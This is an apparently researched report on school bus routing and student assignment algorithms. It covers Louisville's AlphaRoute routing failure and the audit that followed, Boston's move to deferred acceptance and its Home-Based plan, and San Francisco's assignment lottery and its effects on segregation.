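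A 40-minute limit, used as a constraint, allows every bus to be 40 minutes late. The program treats a bus waiting at the bell and one that comes half an hour later as equally acceptable, so it will schedule the later bus if that reduces the number of buses needed. Boston's 4:00 threshold for elementary dismissals had a similar flaw.

To make lateness rare, the district could have penalized each minute of it, so that the program would allow a long wait only where it saved a lot. The district could also have limited the number of late arrivals. For example, letting at most 5 percent of afternoon arrivals be more than 10 minutes late would allow 70 in a plan with about 1,400 arrivals.

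The allowance let one bus serve several schools that start or finish at the same time, which the district may not have foreseen. Bus 1332 served three schools with a 7:40 bell, and when the auditors watched, it left the first at 6:50. In the afternoon, nearly a quarter of bus assignments covered two or more schools with the same dismissal time, and one bus had five. A bus can't be at all of its schools when the bell rings, so the plan required some schools to look after waiting children. None of the seven other districts the auditors surveyed allowed buses to come more than 15 minutes after dismissal.

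AlphaRoute's routes went beyond even that allowance. Staff at one school noticed that buses were not due until more than an hour after dismissal. The central office replied, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school."

### Questions that nobody asked

AlphaRoute's form had no place to enter boarding times for children in wheelchairs, who take much longer to board than other children. It also left out small vehicles for students in remote places and whether some schools could have longer days than others, which would have allowed more combinations of bell times. The company may have covered some of these subjects in conversation with the district. Other documents show, for example, that the district had told the company not to put elementary students on buses with older ones.

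The form did ask how far students could walk to a stop, and the district said it was willing to increase the distance. But a distance limit doesn't rule out a dangerous walk. One stop in the plan required two students to cross Bardstown Road, a large road, at a point with no crosswalk. The program also seems to have treated some daycare centers as children's homes, which only had to be within walking distance of a stop. One principal said a bus left 40 students half a mile from their daycare on the first day.

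The most serious omission was probably ridership. AlphaRoute planned a seat for every student eligible for a bus, about 62,700, but drivers counted around 51,100 riders on December mornings, which left nearly one seat in five empty. Some families may have given up on the bus after the breakdown. But the state's figure for the year before was also about 50,000, so eligibility was a poor proxy for ridership.

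Because not every eligible student rides, many districts use past ridership counts to assign more students to a bus than it has seats. AlphaRoute requested ridership data in June 2023, after the start times were final, and the district appears to have sent a list of eligible students instead. One leader told the auditors that the district relied on "gut feeling". So the plan assumed too many passengers and too little time to collect them. A more accurate passenger count might have freed some of the buses needed to allow more time for pickups, but someone would have had to calculate whether it freed enough.

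The auditors' model for this is Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has about as many eligible students as Louisville and runs 519 buses on three start times. The comparison suggests that Louisville's problem was solvable, but it is open to dispute because Prismatic had itself worked on Anne Arundel's routes. District staff also pointed out that much of the county's area is water, so the two districts are closer in size than the audit implies.

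The district did answer AlphaRoute's important question about whether students needed the same bus in the morning and the afternoon. Staff allowed different buses, and in two of the frameworks they allowed them whenever this would reduce the number of buses. They didn't seem to realize how much they were conceding. The company believed the change would save 10 percent, but gave the auditors no evidence. In the final plan, at least 80 percent of runs had no matching run in the afternoon. Children had to learn two buses, and an employee who added a morning stop often couldn't tell which of the district's other bus compounds handled the afternoon trip. Total mileage in December was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. Part of the increase may have come from the new assignment plan, but a program that minimizes the number of buses doesn't optimize for mileage unless someone adds it to the objective.

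### Who could have caught the errors?

The district's transportation department had more than 100 years of combined experience in school bus planning. Its director asked to join the planning months before school started, but the leadership refused. The chief operations officer at the time told auditors he wasn't allowed to bring the director to planning meetings with the superintendent. An earlier state audit, in 2020, had recommended involving the department in decisions about school choice.

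Instead, a retired chief of staff and the head of the mapping office, who had once worked in transportation, spoke for the district. Colleagues explained that the director was fairly new and busy with other problems, and that the department's specialists lacked experience or wouldn't be objective. The concern about objectivity has some merit, since staff who have drawn routes by hand for years may defend them. But they were also the people most likely to know how long a stop takes, and the district could have asked them that without letting them decide the plan.

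AlphaRoute's progress reports gave the district little to check. In January 2023 the company sent a list of start times and some charts for a plan with about 570 buses. It mentioned "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students", but didn't say how many students would be affected or by how much. The district had asked for shorter rides, yet it went on with the project after AlphaRoute had disclosed the trade-off, at least in outline. This makes it hard to attribute the change of objective to AlphaRoute alone.

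Routing was normally scheduled to begin in April and finish by July. AlphaRoute delivered its final routes on July 17, and one of its representatives later told the auditors that they were meant to be only about 80 percent complete. Transportation staff worked 35 days in a row to fix them. They had little training in the company's software, so they made most changes by hand and estimated the extra driving time with Google Maps. Drivers received route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of the usual 12 or so, and the sheets lacked directions from the bus compound to the first stop.

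In the auditors' survey, 77 percent of the principals who responded said they had major concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly everyone with concerns had told somebody. Several days before school started, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where buses would probably be 20 to 30 minutes late. They went ahead without adding staff to the parents' telephone line. They could have delayed the first day or brought back the old routes at some schools, but after months of planning for new start times and boundaries, the old routes would no longer have fit.

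The San Francisco researchers had argued that officials should be able to explore plans themselves. Louisville's leaders had two years between the form and the first day of school, but most of the people who could judge a route had only the last few weeks to do so.

### What AlphaRoute and the district replied

AlphaRoute blamed the district for adding about 5,000 stops, an increase of 15 percent, after receiving the final plan. Staff had not always updated travel times or the bus's later trips when they added a stop. Pollio agreed at first that this was a major cause and accepted responsibility.

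The auditors concluded that the district had added many of the stops to repair the plan. They found that AlphaRoute had left out most of two schools, along with stops for about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools. Their estimates for all the repairs add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the 5,000 in dispute. The match is suspiciously close, because the district also approved more than 6,000 school choice applications in July and August, and some of those students must have needed new stops that no contractor could have foreseen. The repairs probably account for much of the 5,000, but not all.

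Hanlon told LPM News that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a stop. He also said that AlphaRoute had delivered a complete plan in May, and that the routes were late because the district asked for another plan and sent new data in mid-June. Emails support part of this account. On June 13 the head of the mapping office sent files with the subject line "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario", which shows that the district was still supplying data in June, but not whether anyone had regarded the May plan as final. Tatia Prieto, who founded Prismatic, replied that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations, according to LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024).

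In a 16-page response to the board, AlphaRoute accused the auditor, Prismatic, of a conflict of interest because it also advises districts on start times and routes. Prieto answered that her firm sells no algorithms or software and had disclosed its work in Maryland when it bid. The concern has some basis, since several board members were soon interested in hiring Prismatic to help with the next year's routes. It matters most for the auditors' estimates and judgments. It matters less for the spreadsheet, which the district and AlphaRoute wrote themselves and which neither seems to have challenged in the responses LPM News describes.

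The district's leaders accepted 16 of the audit's 17 recommendations, according to LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. Pollio told WDRB, a local television station, that the exception concerned finance and that they agreed with everything about transportation. They objected to Prieto's remarks to the board, especially her suggestion that the district was only 17 drivers short. Rob Fulk, the new chief operations officer, called this "patently false". According to WHAS11, he also said that the transportation department now took part in planning.

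### Fewer students to carry

In April 2024 the school board voted to end busing for most magnet students starting the next school year. Before the vote, board member James Craig had argued that it would be negligent to open with more routes than drivers. The auditors had warned that the cut would be inequitable because it would take a choice away from families who can't drive their children to school, and the Louisville branch of the NAACP objected on similar grounds. Prieto thought better routes could make the cut unnecessary. Fulk replied that staff had already trimmed about as much as they could and further delay would put the next year's routes at risk.

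The board resolved the conflict between the district's requirements by changing who was entitled to a bus. A staff member had earlier thought that magnet students could have the worst start times. Now the board decided how much those students' choice of school should count, in a public vote on a proposal that people could understand and oppose. Prismatic Services surveyed parents for a second report, and 6,840 responded between late April and late May, after the board had made its main choice.

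The repairs also affected the assignment plan. The district had required West Louisville families to choose between a near and a far school, partly to avoid placing children in segregated neighborhood schools by default. Many families applied late, which delayed the routes. On the auditors' advice, management said it would assign children to the nearer school if their parents hadn't applied, with a right to transfer to the far one and a bus to get there. With a default, bus planners know earlier where children will go, but some children are placed in schools their families never chose.

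Individual stops could still go wrong three years after the breakdown. The district began the 2026–27 school year with a new superintendent, Brian Yearwood. That August, it moved a sixth grader's stop from her family's driveway to an unsafe road, Schanie reports in *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*. The district blamed a mapping error and moved the stop back less than 24 hours after WDRB first reported the family's concerns.

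## Boston's student assignment: honest rankings and good schools close to home

Louisville's assignment plan gave some families a choice of schools, and Boston has let families choose since the late 1980s. When more families want a school than it has seats, a district needs a rule to decide who gets in. In 2005 Boston replaced the algorithm that used families' rankings to assign students to schools, and in 2013 it changed which schools each family could rank.

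Asking families to rank schools elicits their preferences, but more depends on the answers than in a survey. A parent filling in the form has to consider both which school is best for the child and which answer will get the child a good place. Under some assignment rules, ranking schools in true order of preference can hurt the child's chances of getting a good place.

### The rule Boston used until 2005

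In the early 2000s, children entering kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade could rank up to five schools. The city had three zones, and most elementary and middle schools admitted only children from their own zone. Each school gave first priority to children who already attended it or one of its feeder schools, then to those with a brother or sister there. For half of the seats, children who lived within walking distance came next. A lottery number broke ties.

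*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how the old algorithm used these rankings. The four economists who wrote it had advised the district on replacing the algorithm. The algorithm first assigned each school's seats, in priority order, to children who had ranked it first, and those places were final. It then offered any remaining seats to children who had ranked the school second, and so on down the lists.

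Suppose three schools have one seat each, and three students rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | A | B | C |
| Student 2 | A | B | C |
| Student 3 | B | A | C |

School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and School B's is 2, 3, 1. Under the old rule, students 1 and 2 both apply to A, and student 1 gets the seat. Student 3 is the only one to rank B first and gets its seat. When the program moves to second choices, B is already full, so student 2 ends up at C.

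Student 2 had the strongest claim to B of the three students, but lost the seat by ranking A first. If student 2 had ranked B first, students 2 and 3 would both have applied there in the first step, and student 2 would have won the seat.

### Deferred acceptance

The new algorithm, deferred acceptance, also starts with first choices, but every place is provisional until the end. With the same students and honest rankings, it works like this:

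1. Students 1 and 2 try A, and student 3 tries B. School A provisionally takes student 1 and turns student 2 away. School B provisionally takes student 3.
2. Student 2 tries B. Student 2 has priority over student 3 there, so B takes student 2 and releases student 3.
3. Student 3 tries A, where student 1 has priority, and then C, which has a free seat.

No rejected student has a school left to try, so the places become final. Student 1 gets A, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C.

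Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for families, meaning that no family can gain by misreporting its ranking. The ranking determines only the order in which the program tries the schools. When student 2 reaches B, the student has as strong a claim to a seat as if B had been the first choice, so trying for A first does no harm.

The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the algorithm in 1962, and versions of it place medical residents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Several British regions once matched medical graduates to posts using rules like Boston's old one. *The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, reports that the regions abandoned those rules after participants learned to game them.

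### Why the old rule looked successful

Under the old rule, about 80 percent of Boston's applicants got the school they listed first. The example shows why this figure was a poor proxy for satisfaction.

| | Old rule, honest rankings | Old rule, student 2 lists B first | Deferred acceptance, honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 gets | A | A | A |
| Student 2 gets | C | B | B |
| Student 3 gets | B | C | C |
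| Got the school they listed first | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Every student gets the same school in the last two columns, but the success rate is twice as high under the old rule because student 2 has learned to rank B first. A district that judged its algorithm by the success rate would have kept the old rule.

The old algorithm effectively optimized for this number, since it placed as many children as it could in their listed first choice before considering anything else. It also gave families a reason to rank schools differently from their true preferences. This made the rankings a less reliable guide to what families wanted, which the district needed to know when deciding such things as which schools to expand or where to draw boundaries.

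### Parents who knew and parents who didn't

District officials at first doubted that parents misreported their rankings. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because a child couldn't get in without priority.

In its own guide, the district advised families who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the West Zone gave more precise advice in its October 2003 minutes, suggesting that parents either rank an undersubscribed school first or gamble on a popular one and list a safe school second. In the group's emails, one parent worried that the Philbrick school had become so popular that it "might only be a good #1 selection".

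The district's data for 2001–02 show many families following this kind of advice. The Lyndon school had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. The Quincy school had 112 places, and 187 families ranked it first but only 35 ranked it second. The drop from first to second choices was much smaller at other elementary schools in the two zones. Some families may have had other reasons for these choices, but the drop was largest at schools that had been hard to get into the year before.

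The economists couldn't see families' true preferences, so they looked for a choice that would be a mistake for any family. Under the old rule, a school fills up in the first step if more students list it first than it has seats, so listing it second wastes that choice. Of 15,135 applicants, 2,910 (19 percent) listed two such schools as their top two choices. About 27 percent of these students got none of their choices, compared with under 2 percent of everyone else.

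Much of that gap would exist under any rule, since families who want popular schools are more likely to be disappointed. To isolate the effect of the mistake, the economists deleted the wasted second choice from each list and ran the old algorithm again. Only 63 of the 782 students who had got nothing would then have received one of their listed schools. Those 63 were fewer than one in 200 of all applicants, but this is a lower bound on the harm, because it misses families who lost out in other ways and those who reluctantly gave up on a favorite school.

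The mistake was more common where parents had less help. At the Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, 618 students listed the school first, for 263 seats. Another 536 listed it second and had no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that citywide schools lacked the neighborhood parent groups that passed on advice about local schools.

At a public hearing in June 2005, a Dorchester father who had been through the process 12 times with four children said he had told callers "don't make your first choice your first choice". He said this angered the parents who understood the system and hurt those who didn't. Superintendent Thomas Payzant told the School Committee that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field", and the committee voted for the change that July.

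### Who lost by the change?

In the example, student 3 loses under deferred acceptance. Student 3 got B under the old rule only because student 2, who had higher priority there, ranked A first. Pathak and Sönmez, in *Leveling the Playing Field*, call families who rank schools honestly "sincere" and those who rank them strategically "sophisticated". Under the old rule, a sophisticated family could use its first choice to get ahead of sincere families with higher priority at the same school. Deferred acceptance removed that advantage, but some sincere families must have lost too, because student 3 also ranked the schools honestly and had been lucky to get B.

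No one knows how many families lost a place they would otherwise have had. When the economists ran deferred acceptance on the old rankings, the share of kindergarten applicants who got their listed first choice fell from 77.9 to 73.7 percent, a drop of about 140 children. But many of those first choices were strategic, so the figure doesn't measure how many children would have missed their real favorite.

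The old rule also has a reasonable argument in its favor. A ranking shows the order of a family's preferences but not their strength, a problem that Boston's rescaled start-time ratings shared. Suppose two families with equal priority both prefer A to B, one strongly and the other slightly. Under the old rule, the second family may list B first to be safe, leaving A to the family that wants it more. Deferred acceptance would choose between them by lottery. However, the old rule produces the better result only if both families know the odds, and the Timilty figures suggest that many didn't.

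A strategy-proof algorithm also can't make families rank schools honestly. Brookings' *The opportunities and risks of K-12 student placement algorithms* warns that some still try to outwit deferred acceptance by listing a school that is easier to get into first, which hurts their own chances at the school they prefer. Others may leave out a school they would love but think they can't get, since omitting a school they have no chance of getting doesn't affect their assignment. So even under the new rule, a district may underestimate demand for its most popular schools.

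### Priorities as part of the specification

Boston could have chosen another strategy-proof method, top trading cycles, which lets students trade priorities. Suppose Ana has the first claim to the only seat at school A but prefers school B, while Ben has the first claim to the only seat at B but prefers A. Cleo also wants A, and her claim there comes after Ana's but before Ben's. Deferred acceptance sends Ana to A and Ben to B, although both would rather swap. Top trading cycles makes the swap. Cleo gets neither school in either case, but after the swap she can object that Ben got into A with a weaker claim than hers.

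The choice between the methods depends on what a priority is for. To find out, the economists asked whether people would mind if two such families traded. At first nobody seemed to mind, and a community task force recommended top trading cycles. After months of wider discussion, the district chose deferred acceptance. Payzant explained in a memo that a priority such as the one for having a sibling at a school arguably belongs to one child at one school and shouldn't be traded. New Orleans later tried top trading cycles and dropped it after a year, partly because it was hard to explain to parents.

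Other parts of the specification got less attention. To reserve half of a school's seats for children within walking distance, Boston's program treated the school as two schools of equal size, one with the walking priority and one without. It ranked the half with the priority higher in every applicant's preferences, so it tried that half first.

Filling the reserved half first can undo the policy. Suppose a school has ten seats and 20 applicants, and only the children with odd lottery numbers live nearby. The reserved half takes the nearby children with the best numbers, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The open half then takes the best remaining numbers, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The school admits children 1 to 10, as it would have done without any walking priority. If the open half had been filled first, it would have taken children 1 to 5, and the reserved half would have taken 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. Nearby children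 would then have received eight of the ten places instead of five.

A school board that votes to reserve half of its seats for neighborhood students could get either result. The reserve has a larger effect when few of the applicants live nearby, but nobody could tell how large from the policy's wording.

### A list for every address

The new algorithm left the three zones in place. A family could choose any school in its zone, any school within a mile of home and any citywide school, and some children traveled up to ten miles. *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan* (O'Brien and Hill, 2020) lists complaints about unequal access to good schools, long journeys and the cost of buses.

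In 2012 Boston began a public process to replace the zones, with the goal of "good schools, close to home". Researchers at MIT used past data to compare possible systems, and in March 2013 the School Committee adopted the one they had designed, the Home-Based Assignment Plan. It took effect in 2014 for kindergarten and sixth grade, and the district added more grades each year.

The plan gives each family its own list of schools, which the evaluators call a "choice basket". The district sorted schools into four tiers by their students' results on state tests and how those results had changed, with Tier 1 the highest. Every list then had to include:

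- the two nearest Tier 1 schools;
- the four nearest schools in Tier 1 or 2;
- the six nearest schools in Tiers 1 to 3;
- every school within a mile of home.

These groups overlap. An invented family might have the following schools nearby.

| Distance from home | Tier | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 miles | 4 | Yes, within a mile |
| 0.5 miles | 3 | Yes, within a mile |
| 0.8 miles | 2 | Yes, within a mile |
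| 1.2 miles | 3 | Yes, among the six nearest in Tiers 1–3 |
| 1.4 miles | 4 | No |
| 1.5 miles | 2 | Yes, among the four nearest in Tiers 1–2 |
| 1.9 miles | 3 | Yes, among the six nearest in Tiers 1–3 |
| 2.4 miles | 1 | Yes, among the two nearest in Tier 1 |
| 3.1 miles | 1 | Yes, among the two nearest in Tier 1 |

Families could also choose citywide schools, schools a sibling attended and certain special programs. They ranked the schools on their list, and a lottery with priorities still decided who got in.

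The plan works like a small optimization problem. Its objective is to keep the listed schools near home, and its constraint is that every list includes a minimum number of higher-tier schools. The constraint uses a school's tier as a proxy for its quality, and the number of higher-tier schools on the list as a proxy for the child's chance of attending a good one.

Moving a school to a different tier could change a result without any child changing schools. The share of Asian sixth graders at Tier 1 schools jumped between 2015–16 and 2016–17, apparently because the district moved the Quincy Upper School, where more than 45 percent of students were Asian, from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

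### Shorter trips, less mixing

*An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and Contreras, 2018) compared the plan's first three years with the last three years of the zones. The Boston Area Research Initiative, based at Northeastern and Harvard, carried out the study for the district. To study access, the team compared each child's actual list of schools with the list the child would have had under the zones. This part of the design is strong because it compares the two systems for the same children in the same year. To study where children ended up, the team had to compare different years, since no one could know how families would have ranked schools under the other system. Other changes in the city could have affected those results.

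| | Kindergarten, zones | Kindergarten, new plan | Sixth grade, zones | Sixth grade, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of schools a family could choose | 30 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Average distance to school | 1.4 miles | 1.15 miles | 1.8 miles | 1.7 miles |
| Distance for the farthest quarter, at least | 1.95 miles | 1.45 miles | 2.55 miles | 2.3 miles |
| Got their first choice | 72% | 74% | 70% | 78% |

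Kindergartners' trips became about a minute and a half shorter each way, and the longest trips shrank the most. These times come from online maps and don't include the detours a school bus makes, so the actual reduction may differ.

The rise in first choices is hard to interpret because, as under the old algorithm, the school a family ranks first may not be the one it most wants. Families can rank only the schools on their lists, and the plan removed half of the schools from kindergartners' lists. Sixth graders' lists stayed about the same length, but the average number of Tier 1 schools on them fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Some families who would have ranked a distant, popular school first could no longer do so, and the district would count them as satisfied if they got their favorite of the remaining schools.

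Schools became slightly less racially mixed. Black and Latino children made up 74 percent of kindergartners, but the average Black or Latino kindergartner attended a school that was 81 percent Black or Latino. That gap was 7 percentage points, up from 5 under the zones. The gap in sixth grade didn't change. The evaluators call the results "potentially troubling" but not alarming, and think the district could have foreseen them, since the plan kept children closer to home in a segregated city.

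Supporters had also hoped for neighborhood schools, where children who live near each other learn together, but this barely happened. The average neighborhood sent its kindergartners to 10 different schools, down from 11, and its sixth graders to nine, up from eight. The personal lists may explain why. Under the zones, next-door neighbors could usually choose from the same schools, but now two children at opposite ends of a small area could have different nearest Tier 1 schools.

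### Counting schools or counting chances

By the plan's own measure, access to good kindergartens was fairly even. Black children had an average of 2.4 Tier 1 schools on their lists, and white children had 3.0. But Black children tended to live in areas with more schoolchildren, so more families had the same schools on their lists.

To measure this competition, the evaluators divided the number of seats at each school by the number of lists that included the school, then added the results for all the schools on a child's list. A school with 40 seats that appears on 400 lists contributes 0.1. The total is a rough guide to a child's chances, not a true probability, because it treats everyone as equally eager to attend every school on their list.

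| Kindergartners under the new plan | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 seats per competing child, added up | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Attended a Tier 1 school | 12% | 18% | 44% | 43% |
| Attended a Tier 1 or 2 school | 34% | 45% | 69% | 72% |
| Applied in the first round | 64% | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| Got their first choice | 70% | 74% | 81% | 82% |

Black children had 20 percent less access to Tier 1 schools than white children when measured by number of schools, and less than half as much when the measure also accounted for competition for seats. The constraint was met for every kindergartner, but it used the number of schools as a proxy for access and so missed most of the inequality.

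The table also shows a problem that a strategy-proof algorithm can't fix. Boston assigned places in several rounds, and 89 percent of first-round kindergarten applicants got their top choice, compared with under 70 percent in each later round. Even though families couldn't gain by misreporting their rankings, they could lose a lot by applying late. The evaluators calculated that 74 percent of Black children would have received their first choice if timing alone had mattered. The actual figure was 70 percent, and they attribute the difference to competition for seats.

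In sixth grade, the program didn't even satisfy the constraint. The district built each sixth grader's list from the nearest good schools that had a kindergarten, then deleted the ones without a sixth grade. This left more than half of sixth graders in Jamaica Plain and Roslindale, and more than a third in Roxbury, with no Tier 1 school on their lists. Across the city, 27 percent of Black sixth graders and 6 percent of Asian sixth graders had none. As with the promise to Boston's Henderson school about start times, the program didn't do what the district had clearly said it would. Counting the Tier 1 schools on each finished list would have caught the error before any family saw it.

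### Could any assignment rule have worked?

The evaluators' main conclusion is that no assignment system can give everybody good schools close to home when some neighborhoods have no good schools. In Mattapan, a largely Black neighborhood, only 5 percent of kindergartners attended a Tier 1 school, and those who did traveled more than 15 minutes each way. Three neighborhoods in and near downtown had 6 percent of the city's kindergartners but 22 percent of its Tier 1 places.

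Suppose the north of a city has 100 children and 100 school places, 60 of them good. The south has 300 children and 300 places, 40 of them good.

| | Everyone stays near home | Everyone has an equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| Northern children with a good place | 60 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Southern children with a good place | 40 of 300 | 75 of 300 |
| Children who cross the city | 0 | 70 |

To give southern children an equal chance, the district has to send 35 of them north and 35 northern children south. It can also swap fewer children, which shortens travel but leaves their chances less equal. Under all of these options there are exactly 100 good places, and the assignment rule decides who gets them and how far children travel. Only better schools in the south would let the city make access more equal and shorten travel at the same time.

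This reasoning is correct, and Tier 1 schools had room for only about 23 percent of Boston's kindergartners. But that doesn't mean the inequality had to be as large as it was. The evaluators propose changing the minimum to account for competition, which would give families in crowded areas more good schools to choose from. The additional schools would be farther away, and many parents might not rank them because someone has to pick up the child in the afternoon. Nobody seems to have simulated this version, so its benefit is unknown.

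It is also unclear how much of the inequality the plan caused. Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students* says the system worsened segregation and kept Black and Hispanic students out of top schools. The evaluators say it mostly inherited these disparities, and the mix of schools each group attended in kindergarten hardly changed. They also say no group's share in any tier moved by more than 5 percentage points, but their sixth-grade figures contradict this. The share of Black sixth graders in the lowest tier rose from 13 to 22 percent, and the share of Latino sixth graders rose from 5 to 12 percent. The faulty lists may partly explain these increases.

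People had known about the underlying problem for years. In *Superintendent's remarks at school assignment meeting*, published in the Dorchester Reporter, the superintendent recalls parents saying in 2004 that quality mattered most to them and was unevenly spread. A commentary in CommonWealth Magazine says that both supporters and opponents of the new plan made the same point in 2012 and 2013. Asking parents what they wanted had therefore worked, but an assignment algorithm could only act on the part of their answer about which students went to which schools.

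### The plan since the evaluation

The evaluation appeared in July 2018, four years after it was due, according to an article on the Boston Teachers Union website. Civil rights groups, including two that had opposed the new start times the winter before, said in a joint statement that students of color bore most of the harm. Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm "Diminished Integration" at Boston Schools, a Report Found* quotes them as saying that Boston had "waited far too long" to understand the system's effects.

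Daniel O'Brien made three suggestions for fairer assignment when he presented the results to the School Committee. Jehlen (2018), in *The "Home-Based" Assignment report*, describes them as ranging from obvious to expensive and reports that committee members clashed briefly but sharply over what to do.

The district kept the plan. Boston Public Schools' *Student Assignment Policy*, as it stood in 2025, gives each family with a child in kindergarten to eighth grade a list of schools based on its address, while high schools remain open to the whole city. To decide which schools count as good for these lists, the district now uses a broader rating, the School Quality Framework. The policy still promises access to high-quality schools "no matter where they live", but its summary doesn't mention competition for seats.

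Enrollment fell from more than 56,000 in 2017 to 46,800 in 2025–26, WBUR (2025) reports, and the district has proposed closing schools. Fewer children should mean less competition for seats, but each closure changes nearby families' school lists and might leave some of them farther from a good school.

Mayor Michelle Wu promised in her inaugural speech in January 2026 to revisit school assignment. This would be the first change to the system since 2013 (Miller, 2026, *Mayor plans to revamp Boston's school assignment policy*). She said assignment should be "simpler and more predictable" and that students should spend less time on the bus. Those goals favor shorter lists and nearer schools, so a new plan could repeat the old one's results unless good schools are also spread more evenly.

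## San Francisco's assignment lottery: family choice and segregated schools

San Francisco lets families rank any number of its 72 public elementary schools, whereas Boston's plan let the average kindergartner choose among 15. The school district introduced this system in 2011, partly to reduce segregation in its schools. In December 2018 the school board found that segregation had instead increased, and voted to replace the system.

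Eight years later, the lottery still assigns the city's kindergartners. In December 2020 the board approved a replacement designed with Stanford researchers, but the district never put it into effect. In October 2026 the board instead chose neighborhood schools, which would start in 2028.

### How the lottery works

Each January, the families of about 5,000 future kindergartners submit their rankings. Strictly speaking, they rank 159 programs, since one school may offer both a general program and, say, a Cantonese one. When a program has too few seats, the district admits children in this order:

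1. children with a brother or sister there;
2. children who live in the fifth of the city's census tracts with the lowest test scores, an area the district calls CTIP1;
3. children from the school's attendance area, the neighborhood around it (14 citywide schools have none);
4. everyone else.

A separate lottery for each program decides between children with equal priority. Suppose a program has ten seats and 33 applicants, of whom four have siblings there, three live in CTIP1 tracts, six live nearby and 20 live elsewhere. The siblings and the CTIP1 children take seven seats. The six neighbors draw lots for the other three, and the remaining 20 children have no chance of a seat. If a child gets none of the programs on the family's list, the district assigns the child to the nearest school with space, a step it calls designation.

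Until 2018, the district ran these rules through its own version of top trading cycles, a method that lets students trade priorities. Accounts differ on whether this version was strategy-proof, meaning that families could safely rank schools honestly. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) describe it as strategy-proof in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, which is true of the standard method. The Stanford team (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*) found that the district's version was not, possibly because it chose trades to improve results for as many students as possible. On the team's advice, the district switched in 2019 to deferred acceptance, the strategy-proof method that Boston uses.

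### Satisfied rankings, segregated schools

The three main goals of the district's policy were to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, to give children equitable access to opportunities, and to be transparent at every stage.

The system did well at giving families schools they ranked. In 2018–19, 61 percent of kindergarten applicants got their first choice and 80 percent got one of their top three. Years before the redesign, San Francisco Public Press' *As Parents Get More Choice, S.F. Schools Resegregate* noted that most families got their first choice while the district missed its first goal, diversity.

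Allman and colleagues measured the segregation using eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches, a common proxy for poverty. Across the district, 52 percent of elementary students were eligible, but at more than 70 percent of schools the share differed from that average by more than 15 percent. Among kindergartners assigned in 2018–19, 29 percent of Latino children and 26 percent of Black children went to schools with poverty well above average, compared with 6 percent of white children.

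Much of this pattern came from the city's segregated neighborhoods. But Robertson and colleagues report that many schools had become more segregated than the neighborhoods around them, so families' choices must have added to the segregation. The increase since 2011 doesn't show how much the new algorithm contributed, because San Francisco had used other forms of school choice for decades and its population was changing.

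### What the system assumed about families

Robertson and colleagues, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know why a system with attractive mathematical properties had disappointed the people using it. They followed a method called Value Sensitive Design, which compares the values a technology is meant to serve with what happens when people use it. To establish the intended values, they read the district's policies and the economics papers behind the algorithm. They then used three kinds of evidence about families:

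- telephone interviews of 45 minutes with 13 parents, between February and August 2020;
- 128 Reddit posts by 83 people who described using the lottery themselves, written between 2016 and 2020;
- the applications of 4,594 children who entered kindergarten in 2017, which a journalist had obtained through a public records request.

The researchers matched the applications to schools' third-grade test results. They also read a presentation by the district's African American Parent Advisory Council.

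The case for the algorithm assumes that families know the schools. Parents told the researchers that learning about schools was slow and frustrating. Many relied on visits, and one compared the tours to "a full time job". The district's information was scattered and inconsistent, so parents turned to each other and to test scores, which closely follow the wealth and race of a school's students. On Reddit, some said that well-off parents dismissed good schools because of racist and classist stereotypes.

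The theory also assumes that families have settled preferences before they fill in the form. In practice, parents formed their preferences as they searched, and their friends heavily influenced them. White, well-off parents admitted that their peers strongly favored a small set of schools. A strategy-proof algorithm lets parents rank schools honestly without hurting their chances, but they can still base those rankings on rumor.

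Families also need time and transportation. One mother of a child with special needs had no car, and a district counselor had suggested a school three blocks uphill from her. She said she could never get there with her child in the rain. San Francisco guarantees buses only to the roughly 3 percent of students who qualify through special education, so the right to rank a school across the city is much more useful to a family with a car and a flexible job.

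Unequal time may also explain why some families list far more schools than others. In the 2017 data, families with the CTIP1 priority ranked 5.5 schools on average and other families 11.6, while white families ranked 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that long lists are a sign of strategic behavior, but this seems doubtful, because under a strategy-proof rule families do best by listing every acceptable school. The researchers also acknowledge another explanation, that families with priority can keep their lists short because 96 percent of them got their first choice. That can't be the whole reason, since Allman and colleagues still found differences by race and income after accounting for the priority.

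Listing only a few programs can hurt a family without priority, because each program has its own draw and every extra program listed is another chance at a seat. If a child had a 10 percent chance at each program, listing two would give a 19 percent chance of getting into at least one, and listing ten would give a 65 percent chance. In 2018–19 the median Black family listed two programs and the median white family listed ten.

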